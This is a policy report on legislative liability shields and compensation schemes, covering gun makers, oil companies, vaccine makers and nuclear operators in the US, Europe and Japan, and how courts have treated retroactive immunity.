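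Several Republican senators agreed to vote for the act only after their leaders promised to reconsider the clause. Congress repealed the clause in February 2003 and told the courts to proceed as if it had never existed. Later research found no link between thimerosal and autism, so most of the parents would probably have lost on the merits.

### Gun makers and sellers

In August 1999 a man who could not legally own a gun shot five people at a Jewish community centre near Los Angeles and then killed Joseph Ileto, a postal worker. The survivors and Ileto's family sued companies that had made or distributed the killer's guns. They claimed the companies deliberately sold more guns than lawful buyers wanted, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2003 that California law allowed such claims against Glock, the Chinese manufacturer China North Industries and a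 distributor.

About thirty cities and counties had also sued the gun industry since 1998. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, declaring that such suits burdened interstate commerce and that judges were stretching the common law.

The Defense Department supported the bill, telling senators that limiting the lawsuits would help national security because the gun industry equips American troops. That argument might have justified protecting the few companies with military contracts, but the law covers every federally licensed manufacturer and dealer, including the many that have never sold a weapon to the armed forces.

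*Ileto v. Glock, Inc* (Graber, 2009) upheld the dismissal of the claims against Glock and the distributor, and Congress gave these plaintiffs no compensation fund in return. The claims against China North survived because it had no federal licence. The act also has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut used this exception to obtain a $73 million settlement in 2022, mostly from the insurers of the bankrupt gun maker Remington.

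### Shields that Congress refused

Refiners used to add a chemical called MTBE to petrol to make it burn more cleanly. It leaked from storage tanks and contaminated drinking water, and water suppliers sued. In 2003 House leaders put a liability shield for MTBE makers into an energy bill, arguing that Congress had pushed refiners towards such additives. The shield would have ended product liability claims filed on or after 5 September 2003, more than two months before the vote. New Hampshire had sued later that September, and both its Republican senators helped to block the bill, which received 57 of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The House tried again in 2005, but negotiators dropped the shield from the final law. In 2013 a jury ordered ExxonMobil to pay New Hampshire $236 million.

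Businesses asked for protection again during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 Senate Republicans proposed a bill that would have let people who caught the virus sue a business, school or hospital only if it had been grossly negligent and had made no reasonable effort to follow official guidance. The bill would have covered exposures as far back as December 2019. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, made this protection a condition for further economic relief, but he dropped the demand in December so that a relief bill could pass. Many states passed their own versions.

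The latest attempt to cancel claims would protect fossil fuel companies. Cities and states have sued oil companies over the costs of climate change, and Vermont and New York have passed laws that charge the companies for past emissions. New York's law would cost them $75 billion over 25 years, according to an article on the website of Rep. Harriet Hageman's office. In April 2026, Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which would dismiss pending climate suits on the day it became law and void the state charges. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a companion bill. "Energy security is national security," Hageman says in her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill To Shield American Energy Producers* (2026), which also objects to "the retroactive punishment of lawful activity".

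Her complaint about retroactivity has some force against the state charges, which are new and apply to old emissions, but less against lawsuits based on older rules about nuisance and misleading customers. The bill would cancel existing claims under those rules, so it would also change the legal consequences of past conduct. The Sierra Club's *Republicans in Congress Push "Climate Shakedown" Bill That Permanently Shields Big Oil* condemns the bill as sweeping immunity for the industry.

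The House sent the bill, H.R. 8330, to its Judiciary Committee (*Stop Climate Shakedowns Act of 2026*, 2026). Clark and Brugger (2026), in *Senate Republicans introduce bill to shield oil and gas industry*, judged the bill highly unlikely to win the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then.

A firm usually needs support from both parties to get retroactive protection from Congress, however vital its product is. The gun law passed the Senate by 65 votes to 31 with support from both parties, while the three refused shields all lacked enough support from Democrats. The strength of the national-interest argument does not explain these outcomes, because energy supply and reopening the economy were at least as important to the country as pistols. The plaintiffs' political weight better explains the MTBE outcome,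 since senators were defending their own states' claims, but it does not explain the gun law, which ended suits by cities.

### What American courts allow

American courts rarely block a retroactive immunity that Congress has passed. They presume that laws do not apply retroactively, but Congress can overcome that presumption with clear wording. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer for sexual harassment, and Congress allowed damages for such claims while her case was on appeal. The Supreme Court refused to let her collect them because Congress had not clearly applied the new remedy to past conduct. Plaintiffs can use the same rule to argue that a vaguely worded immunity does not cover past conduct.

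When the wording is clear, plaintiffs have to argue that the law violates due process, and the test for economic legislation is lenient. Congress needs a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it, including a rational reason for making the law retroactive. Bownes accepted the weapons contractors' embarrassment as a sufficient reason and said it was not for judges to question how serious it was. In *Ileto*, the plaintiffs argued that the gun industry faced few lawsuits and could easily survive them. Graber replied that the court only had to ask whether Congress had been irrational. No judge in either case tested whether the firms needed protection.

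Another objection is based on the separation of powers. Congress had promised to return property seized during the Civil War to owners who had stayed loyal to the Union, and the Supreme Court had held that owners with a presidential pardon counted as loyal. Congress then ordered courts to treat a pardon as proof of disloyalty. In *United States v. Klein* (1872), the Supreme Court refused, because Congress was telling judges what the evidence meant in pending cases.

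The Court has since greatly narrowed *Klein*. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), environmental groups had sued to stop logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Congress set new rules for those forests and declared, naming two of the cases, that following the new rules would satisfy the old laws. The Court upheld this because Congress had changed the law and left judges to decide whether the government had complied. Judge Walker applied the same reasoning to the telephone cases, quoting an appeals court's remark that judges tolerate such statutes if they change the law "in any detectable way".

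*Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) went further. More than a thousand victims of terrorism had won judgments against Iran and wanted to collect them from about $1.75 billion in bonds belonging to Iran's central bank. Congress passed a law that made those bonds available to them and identified the case by its docket number. Six justices upheld it. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts complained that Congress had picked the winner of a particular case.

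In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), a Michigan man was challenging the government's decision to take land into trust for a tribe that ran a casino there when Congress ordered that any suit about the land "shall be promptly dismissed". The Supreme Court again sided with Congress, but only four justices agreed that a bare order like this counts as a change in the law. Two others joined them in the result because the defendant was the government, which can withdraw its consent to be sued. A private company could not rely on that reason, so Congress would be safer giving judges a new legal standard to apply, as it did in the gun law and section 802.

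Victims have also argued that a lawsuit is property, so the government must pay them if it takes the lawsuit away. Courts accept part of this argument. The Supreme Court has called a legal claim a "species of property", which means that the state cannot destroy it through an unfair procedure. But in *Hammond*, Bownes held that an injury claim does not become a vested right until the plaintiff has a final judgment that no court can review. The older cases that protected vested rights involved land, contracts and fixed sums of money. Anderson justified the distinction on the grounds that people invest in contracts expecting to be paid, but make no such investment in an injury claim, and that the value of an injury claim is uncertain until the plaintiff wins.

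In 2008, Judge Farrell of the District of Columbia's highest court reached the same result in a suit that the District and several shooting victims had brought under a local law that made assault weapon manufacturers strictly liable.

Claims under the government's own contracts are harder for Congress to cancel. A 1980 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discusses *Lynch v. United States* (1934), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not simply cancel war risk insurance policies the government had sold. A supplier with an indemnity clause is therefore better protected against Congress later changing the law than the people its product injures.

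The best argument against this body of law is in Judge Marsha Berzon's dissent in *Ileto*. She pointed out that the plaintiffs had spent time and money on their case and could have settled it for money, so it had value before judgment. She also thought the gun law differed from the earlier ones. The weapons test plaintiffs could claim against the government or apply for veterans' benefits, and in *Duke Power* (1978), a case on nuclear accidents, the Supreme Court had left open whether Congress could abolish injury claims without offering any substitute. Graber answered that the gun law has exceptions and that the suit against China North could continue, but this did not help plaintiffs whose claims fell outside the exceptions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, and the question from *Duke Power* remains open.

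Some state constitutions are stricter. The Texas constitution forbids retroactive laws, but in 2003 the legislature limited the asbestos liability that certain companies had acquired through old mergers. The law seemed to benefit only one company, Crown Cork & Seal, and it ended a suit by John Robinson, who was dying of an asbestos cancer, and his wife Barbara. In 2010 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to them. It weighed the public interest in the law against the right the couple had lost, and found the public interest slight. If the federal courts had applied the same test, the Warner Amendment would have been harder to defend.

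### A stricter test in Europe

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, a legislature may change civil law retroactively, but it may not intervene to influence the outcome of a pending case except on "compelling grounds of the general interest". The European Court of Human Rights derives this test from the right to a fair trial. It also treats an injury claim as a possession, even before judgment, if national law gives the claim a solid basis.

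The European Court of Human Rights developed the test in *Stran Greek Refineries v. Greece* (1994). Greece's military government had agreed to let a businessman build an oil refinery, but after democracy returned, the new government cancelled the contract. Arbitrators awarded his company more than $16 million. Greece challenged the award in its own courts and lost twice. While the case was before the highest court, parliament passed a law that declared such awards void. The European court found that Greece had intervened decisively to win its own case, and ordered it to pay.

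In *Zielinski v. France* (1999), social security employees were suing over an unpaid allowance when parliament set the amount at a level that suited the employers. The European Court of Human Rights held that the financial risk to the social security system did not by itself justify this. In *Maurice v. France* (2005), a laboratory at a Paris hospital mixed up two patients' prenatal tests and told a couple that their unborn child was healthy when she had a severe hereditary disease. French courts had allowed such parents to recover the lifelong cost of the disability until parliament abolished the claim in 2002, including for pending suits. The European Court accepted that France could change the rule for the future, but not that it could take away the parents' existing claim without adequate compensation.

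The case closest to the American immunities came from Belgium. After several collisions, shipowners sued the state over careless harbour pilots, whom the law required them to use. In 1988 Belgium abolished liability for the pilots' mistakes, going back thirty years, partly because the claims could have cost the state billions of francs. In *Pressos Compania Naviera v. Belgium* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the shipowners' claims became their possessions as soon as the damage occurred. Under American law, they would have had no vested right in those claims until final judgment.

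In 1996, France passed a retroactive law protecting banks after borrowers had begun to challenge loans with defective paperwork. The government offered a strong national-interest justification, that the law protected the stability of the banking system. But in *Vezon v. France* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found no evidence that the claims would have endangered the banks or the economy, and ruled against France. The court examined whether the danger was real, a question Bownes and Graber thought judges should leave to Congress.

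Governments sometimes pass the test. In 1997 the court let Britain retroactively close a technical gap in its tax rules, because the building societies that sued were trying to exploit a drafting error. Even when a government loses, the ruling does not strike down the national law. The government usually has to compensate the victims, so a European country can still protect a firm after a disaster if it is willing to pay them itself, which resembles indemnity.

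### Why timing decides so much

| Stage of the claim when the legislature acts | United States Congress | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, no suit yet | Can end the claim for any rational reason | Claim already protected if national law clearly supports it |
| Suit pending | Can end it by changing the law and clearly covering pending suits | State also needs compelling grounds for intervening in the case |
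| Plaintiff has won, appeal pending | Same as a pending suit | Same test, and harder for the state to meet |
| Final judgment | Cannot make federal courts reopen it | Protected |

Long lawsuits give Congress time to cancel the claims. Mary Hammond's suit was six years old when Congress acted, the *Ileto* suit was four, and *Hepting* was two and a half. None had reached trial. New Hampshire's case against ExxonMobil lasted from 2003 until 2016, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's last appeal. Congress could have cancelled the claim at any time in those thirteen years, including the three years after the jury's verdict.

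A company that hopes for immunity therefore has a reason to delay. Each motion and appeal keeps its opponents' claims open to cancellation by Congress, and a few more years of litigation cost little compared with a billion-dollar judgment. Victims have a reason to settle early. In 2004, families of people shot by the Washington snipers in 2002 took about $2.5 million from a gun dealer and a manufacturer, a year before the gun law would have threatened their suit. A settlement turns an uncertain claim into money or a contract, but a plaintiff who settles under the threat of immunity will probably accept less.

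The protection for final judgments also helps firms. In *Plaut*, the Supreme Court stopped Congress from reviving investors' suits that courts had already dismissed as too late. The parents in the thimerosal cases benefited from the repeal because Congress acted within three months, before courts had finally dismissed their suits. The AT&T customers' cases ended for good in 2012, so Congress could now repeal section 802 but could not order the courts to reopen them.

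## How do the vaccine and nuclear schemes limit liability?

The telephone companies and gun makers paid nothing for the protection Congress gave them. Vaccine makers and nuclear plant operators mostly got theirs before anyone was hurt, while they could still refuse to supply, and most of them accepted a tax, a shared levy or closer regulation in return. Insurers played a large part in these bargains, because manufacturers had a concrete reason to stop making a product when insurers refused to cover it or offered far too little cover.

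### Insurers leave the swine flu programme

On 5 January 1976 Bruce Dull, an official at the Center for Disease Control, warned that lawsuits might drive vaccine makers out of business and recommended a law to indemnify them, according to the National Academies' *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*. A few weeks later swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. In March President Gerald Ford decided to offer a vaccine to the whole population.

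Manufacturers were already nervous because of *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974). A Texas baby had caught polio after taking an oral vaccine, and a federal appeals court held Wyeth liable because nobody had warned her parents that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause the disease. *Vaccines and Product Liability*, a 1985 article, interpreted the ruling to mean that manufacturers would pay for any condition a jury attributed to a vaccine, whatever warning they had given.

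In mid-June the parent company of Parke-Davis, one of the four swine flu vaccine makers, told President Ford that its insurer would not cover the programme. The law review article *Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations* records that the other three reported similar trouble. Members of Congress questioned insurance executives at a televised hearing. The insurers then proposed to pool the risk at very high prices, but they could not find enough underwriters for the largest losses.

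The insurers were worried about lawsuits, even though they were not predicting that the vaccine would be dangerous. If tens of millions of people had the injection, some would fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence and sue, and nobody could estimate the cost of defending those cases.

Congress gave way on 10 August, shortly after an unexplained outbreak of pneumonia in Philadelphia frightened the public. The *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* made the United States the only defendant in suits over injuries from the vaccine. Injured people could sue the government on any legal theory that their state would have allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability. Congress also waived the government's defence for policy decisions, the same defence that later defeated claims by people who had attended nuclear weapons tests.

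The manufacturers had to accept that they could make no profit on the swine flu vaccine and that the government could recover its costs from any company that had been negligent or had broken its contract. Congress required regular reports explaining any decision not to recover those costs.

The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000 claims seeking about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600, according to the GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*. The GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* reports that the 45 million injections later led to almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits. The government eventually paid roughly $90 million.

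The insurers were right that the programme would attract thousands of claims and that some of the injuries would be real. But $90 million is about 3 percent of what the claimants had asked for, and the companies could probably have insured against a loss of that size if anyone had known the figure in advance. Insurers refuse risks they cannot price, so a refusal does not show that the risk is large enough to ruin the firm.

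### The childhood vaccine law of 1986

Ten years later the trouble was lawsuits over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough that parents blamed for seizures and brain damage. Justice Antonin Scalia later recounted that families filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it, and the third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

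Parents' groups wanted reform too, because families who sued usually waited years and often lost. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault fund. The act also required doctors and manufacturers to report suspected injuries, so the companies accepted more scrutiny in return for fewer lawsuits.

A tax on each vaccine dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, according to an overview by HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that reviews the medical evidence. The manufacturer can pass the tax on to buyers.

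An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. One of eight *special masters*, who work much like judges, decides the case. The special master presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if it matches the government's *injury table*, which lists known injuries for each vaccine and the time within which they appear. A severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, is in the table. Anyone whose injury is not in the table must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

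Successful petitioners receive their medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The fund also pays reasonable legal fees, even for unsuccessful claims brought in good faith. Petitioners can sue the manufacturer if they reject the result, or if they withdraw because the special master has not decided within 240 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

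People who sue cannot hold a manufacturer liable for "unavoidable" side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP injection in 1992, and her parents later tested this rule. They first filed a petition, a month after the government deleted her seizure disorder from the table, and a special master rejected it. They then sued Wyeth, arguing that her injuries were avoidable because a safer design had been possible.

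In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that the word "unavoidable" in the statute takes the vaccine's design as given, so nobody can sue a company for not designing it differently. He argued that Congress had left design to federal regulators and the compensation fund. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that regulators approve vaccines without comparing them with better alternatives, and that the ruling left nobody responsible for making manufacturers improve old products. People can still sue over contaminated batches and, in some cases, over warnings.

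By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions. Special masters and judges had found 13,310 compensable and dismissed 13,360, and the fund had paid out about $5.6 billion, including legal fees, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The average award is about $378,000. Around 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

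The dismissals include more than 4,000 from 2011 and 2012, mostly of claims that vaccines caused autism, a theory the special masters had already rejected in test cases. Petitioners now do much better. Between June 2024 and November 2025, the fund compensated about 85 percent of the cases it closed (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*), and 94 percent of new petitions involved adults. Most petitions now concern flu vaccine, often a shoulder injury from the needle. A typical petition still takes two to three years to resolve.

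The vaccine scheme's rules on older injuries favor injured people in two ways. Congress let anyone whose injury predated October 1988 apply for compensation until early 1991, which explains why the fund received 4,210 petitions in fiscal years 1990 and 1991 and fewer than 200 the year after. The limits on lawsuits cover only vaccines given after the scheme began, so families could still choose to sue manufacturers over earlier ones.

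The injury table can also apply retroactively. When the Secretary adds an injury, people who suffered it in the previous eight years have two years to apply. This rule became important when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, became Secretary in 2025. Journalists have speculated that he may add autism to the table. In October 2026 he launched a programme to study and document health problems that people report after vaccination, including a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health (*US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

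The manufacturers' protection depends on a table that an unsympathetic official can rewrite. If Kennedy added autism to it, a court might block the change, since research has found no link. If the change stood, the fund could run out of money. It held about $4.6 billion in September 2024, enough for roughly 12,000 average awards, and far more families than that have a child with autism. If even a small share of them applied, the eight special masters could not decide the petitions within 240 days, so families could leave the scheme and sue the manufacturers, although *Bruesewitz* would still bar claims over design.

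### The PREP Act and its small fund

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 gives much stronger protection than the childhood vaccine law, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services can invoke it without Congress's approval. The Secretary declares that a disease or other threat is, or might credibly become, a public health emergency, and lists the products, activities and dates covered. Everyone involved in supplying those products, from the manufacturer and its suppliers to the pharmacist, then has legal immunity.

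HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026), a recent example, responded to an outbreak of Andes virus on the cruise ship *Hondius* in spring 2026. The virus can spread between people and kills over a third of patients with severe breathing symptoms, and no approved treatment existed. The declaration shields suppliers of experimental treatments from liability, but only when the treatments are taken voluntarily by people who may have been exposed on the ship or by their close contacts. It ran until 18 July, with another month to dispose of leftover stock.

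According to the department's notice, the immunity bars claims such as those for negligence in creating a vaccine or for prescribing the wrong dose. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so even a grossly negligent company is not liable. The plaintiff must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that very probably outweighed the benefit. Even then, a manufacturer whose conduct falls under federal drug regulation is not liable unless the government has taken enforcement action against it.

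Most PREP Act declarations apply only to the future, but the Secretary can backdate one. The COVID-19 declaration, issued on 10 March 2020, took effect from 4 February. The five weeks probably made little practical difference, because the first vaccine was ten months away and few people had yet received a covered treatment. Still, anyone injured by a covered product in that period lost an existing claim without a vote in Congress. The Andes virus declaration took effect only when it was signed.

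Injured people can apply to a separate fund, which is much less generous than the one for childhood vaccines. They must generally apply within a year of receiving the product and prove causation with "compelling, reliable, valid" medical evidence. No court can review a refusal. The fund pays nothing for pain and suffering or for lawyers, and caps payments for lost income at $50,000 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025). It covers only costs that insurance or other programmes have not paid. One recipient with Guillain-Barré syndrome received $30.93, according to HRSA's list of awards from April 2025.

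The government designed this fund for rare use. It received 491 claims in its first decade, then 13,333 claims related to COVID-19 by mid-2024, according to a GAO study reported in MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024).

| Position in mid-2026 | Childhood vaccine fund | PREP Act fund |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
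| Found eligible for payment | 13,310 (50 percent) | 149 (2 percent) |
| Actually paid | About 13,300 awards | 90 claims |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |

The PREP Act figures come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Of the 7,855 people the fund had turned down, 2,673 had missed the one-year deadline and 3,081 had not sent the required medical records, so weak medical evidence does not explain most of the refusals. Many might have met both requirements with a lawyer, but the fund does not pay for one. Some would have lost anywhere, since illness after an injection is often a coincidence.

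COVID-19 vaccines remain under the PREP Act until the end of 2029. The government said in June 2026 that it will end the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 devices on 26 December 2026 and for drugs and vaccines on 29 June 2027, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). Ending the authorisations does not itself end the immunity, but the PREP Act protects only products that regulators have approved or authorised. A manufacturer without ordinary approval should therefore lose protection for anything it sells after its authorisation ends. Moving the COVID-19 vaccines into the more generous fund would require Congress to tax them and the Secretary to add them to the table.

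### Why reactor makers would not proceed in 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few wanted to build a plant. In March 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident at a reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had no accident record to base premiums on. They formed pools and offered $60 million of cover per plant, which was more than they had ever offered for a single risk but less than 1 percent of the estimated property damage.

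General Electric and Westinghouse earned most of their money from other products, and their executives told Congress that they would not risk their companies on reactors. Utilities were equally reluctant, and a purely voluntary industry would probably have stalled. The government could have built the plants itself, which many Democrats preferred.

Congress instead passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Each operator had to buy all the insurance available, which was $60 million. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the law capped total liability at $560 million. The protection covers anyone who might be liable, so a person injured by a faulty valve can sue its manufacturer, but the operator's insurance and the government would pay. Congress meant the law to last ten years, expecting that insurers would have experience to work from by then. It has renewed the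 act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, through the end of 2065.

### How one accident would pass through the layers

Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant today causes $30 billion of off-site damage to people and property. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this insurance to every plant in the country.

Every reactor operator then has to pay a levy, even if the major accident happened at a competitor's plant. The law has required this since 1975, and the maximum is now about $158 million per reactor, paid in instalments of up to about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the levy can raise about $15 billion, though the last instalment arrives more than six years after the first. Operators may owe another 5 percent for legal costs, which would bring the combined total to about $16.3 billion.

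Nobody is legally obliged to pay the remaining $14 billion or so. The law commits Congress to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully, and requires the President to propose a plan. Congress could raise more money from the industry, use taxes, or pay only part of the claims. A court can release no more than 15 percent of the fund until it has approved a plan for sharing out the money. Householders can't protect themselves separately, because ordinary home insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

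Taxpayers once covered part of the liability through a $500 million government promise. As the number of reactors grew, the levy gradually replaced that promise, which ended for large commercial reactors in 1982. The liability limit has also risen from $560 million to $16.3 billion, much faster than inflation, so the terms became stricter for the industry after its first plants were running.

The levy is unusual because the operator that caused the accident pays the same per reactor as everyone else. If that operator owned a single reactor, it would pay $158 million, about half of one percent of the $30 billion of damage outside its plant. Constellation, the largest operator, would owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The levy therefore gives companies a reason to monitor each other's safety, but little extra reason to be careful themselves. The operator that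 caused the accident still loses its reactor and pays for most of the cleanup, which together may cost it more than the levy.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends the cap and proposes a similar one for AI developers. Against the usual objection that a cap makes companies less careful, Trout argues that a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns anyway. If lawmakers set the cap above that amount and require insurance, victims collect more than they could from a bankrupt company, and premiums turn a remote loss into a yearly cost. Insurers also inspect plants and share safety advice because they have money at stake.

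This argument fits the owners of one or two reactors, who often hold them in a subsidiary with few other assets, but it fits a company worth $100 billion less well. Only the first $500 million is really insurance. The levy comes due after an accident, so it does not vary with how well a company runs its plant.

### When operators give up their defences

The U.S. nuclear scheme, which Trout describes as strict liability, imposes it only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Congress added this provision in 1966. The commission must find that a plant released a substantial amount of radiation and that substantial damage resulted or probably will. After the declaration, operators can no longer argue that they were careful, that the victim was at fault, or that the victim sued too late under a short state deadline. Victims must still prove that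 radiation caused their injuries.

The commission has never made such a declaration. The best candidate was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted and about 140,000 people left the area. The commission decided in 1980 that the accident had not released enough radiation or caused enough damage to qualify, so injured people had to prove carelessness under ordinary state law.

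### The cap in the Supreme Court

A challenge to the cap reached the Supreme Court a year before the Three Mile Island accident. People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that the cap would deprive them of compensation without due process. A federal judge, James McMillan, agreed in 1977. He found that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, tended to encourage irresponsibility, and gave victims nothing in exchange for the rights they lost.

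In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the district court. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could reasonably limit liability to attract private investment, and that the amount was for legislators to decide. He rejected the argument that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, because it did not affect federal licensing and the utility itself would probably suffer heavy losses in an accident.

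Burger also thought that the victims had received a fair substitute. After a catastrophe, an ordinary lawsuit against a utility would probably have bankrupted it, whereas Price-Anderson offered an assured fund, a waiver of defences and Congress's commitment to act. Congress's commitment is the weakest of these, because it does not bind later Congresses. The waiver also proved less useful than he supposed, because regulators declined to use it two years later.

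### Three Mile Island and the 1988 amendments

Within days of the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers opened an office nearby and paid the living expenses of families who had left. They later settled claims for lost business and some claims of illness. The site's own insurance covered the total of about $71 million, including legal costs, so no other operator had to contribute to these costs. Price-Anderson does not cover reactor cleanup, which cost about $1 billion. The owner, its customers, other utilities and the government shared that bill.

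About 2,000 people also claimed that radiation had made them ill. In 1986 a federal appeals court sent some of their cases back to state courts, ruling that federal judges had no authority to hear them because the accident had not been an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In 1988 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Amendments Act, which allowed suits over any nuclear accident to move to federal court, including suits already pending.

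This retroactive law was modest, since it moved the claims without cancelling them, but it still ended some. One group of plaintiffs had filed in Mississippi, which allowed more time to sue. The 1988 act required judges to apply the law of the state where the accident took place, and those plaintiffs had missed Pennsylvania's deadline. The appeals court upheld this result in 1996. Most of the other plaintiffs lost because they could not prove they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses, and the litigation ended in the early 2000s.

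### Contractors who pay almost nothing

The Energy Department must indemnify the contractors that run its nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories against liability for nuclear accidents, up to a limit that has exceeded $10 billion since 2005. Unlike the utilities, these contractors buy no insurance and pay no levy, and the indemnity applies even if they were grossly negligent.

One example is the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs. Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975, and Rockwell International ran it after that. Fires and leaks spread plutonium over nearby land, and landowners sued in 1990. They settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the companies' contracts entitled them to recover from the government. Rockwell had also pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine, which the indemnity did not cover.

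Because the indemnity covers even careless contractors, Congress let the Department of Energy fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules in the 1988 amendments, though it initially exempted several non-profit laboratories. The fines are small compared with the liabilities that the indemnity removes.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

By contrast, the rule Japan adopted in 1961 makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit and regardless of fault, and nobody else is liable. The operator must arrange financial security, which was ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) per site in 2011.

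In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and over 150,000 people left their homes. Japanese law excuses a nuclear operator from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could have claimed that defence, but the government said it did not apply. The company therefore owed compensation far beyond the financial security it held, and would probably have gone bankrupt.

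The government kept TEPCO in business with public money and left its liability in place. In 2011 parliament created a public body that gives TEPCO funds to pay claims as they arise. TEPCO repays the money over decades from its profits. Other nuclear utilities pay annual contributions, which they partly recover through electricity bills. In 2012 the public body bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half the votes.

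TEPCO has paid more than ¥11 trillion in compensation (over $70 billion at recent exchange rates), which is more than four times the American limit. The residents who left have mostly been able to claim for lost homes, income and distress, though many have called the payments too low and sued for more. The reactor makers, including General Electric and Toshiba, paid nothing, because the law makes only the operator liable. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to the residents for failing to make TEPCO build better defences.

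TEPCO faced unlimited liability, but it did not adequately protect its backup generators even after its own staff calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise above 15 metres at the site. The rule may have had little effect because TEPCO could never have paid for all the damage. It did not lead to personal consequences for the managers either. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in June 2025.

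### What the firms gave, and who bears the largest losses

| Scheme | What the firms gave in return | Who bears the largest losses |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine (1976) | No profit, and repayment if they were negligent | Taxpayers |
| Childhood vaccines (1986) | A tax on each dose, and injury reporting | The fund, and in the end vaccine buyers |
| PREP Act (2005) | Supply in an emergency, but no payment | Injured people, with a little help from taxpayers |
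| Price-Anderson, utilities | Compulsory insurance, a shared levy, federal licensing | Victims, unless Congress votes them money |
| Price-Anderson, Energy Department contractors | Exposure to safety fines | Taxpayers |
| Japan (1961 and 2011) | Unlimited liability, then majority control and repayment | TEPCO, other utilities and their customers, with state credit |

The size of the risk does not determine how much firms gave in return for protection. PREP Act manufacturers have the broadest immunity and gave the least for it, possibly because in an emergency the government wants the product at once and has little time to negotiate. Officials also wrote the 1976 law in a hurry, but they kept the government's right to recover money from negligent manufacturers. Congress could have put the same clause in the PREP Act without deterring careful companies.

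Firms also seem to concede more when the legislature can toughen the terms later. Utilities had sunk billions into reactors by 1975 and could hardly abandon them when Congress introduced the levy. A vaccine maker can stop production much more easily, so Congress has less power to toughen its terms.

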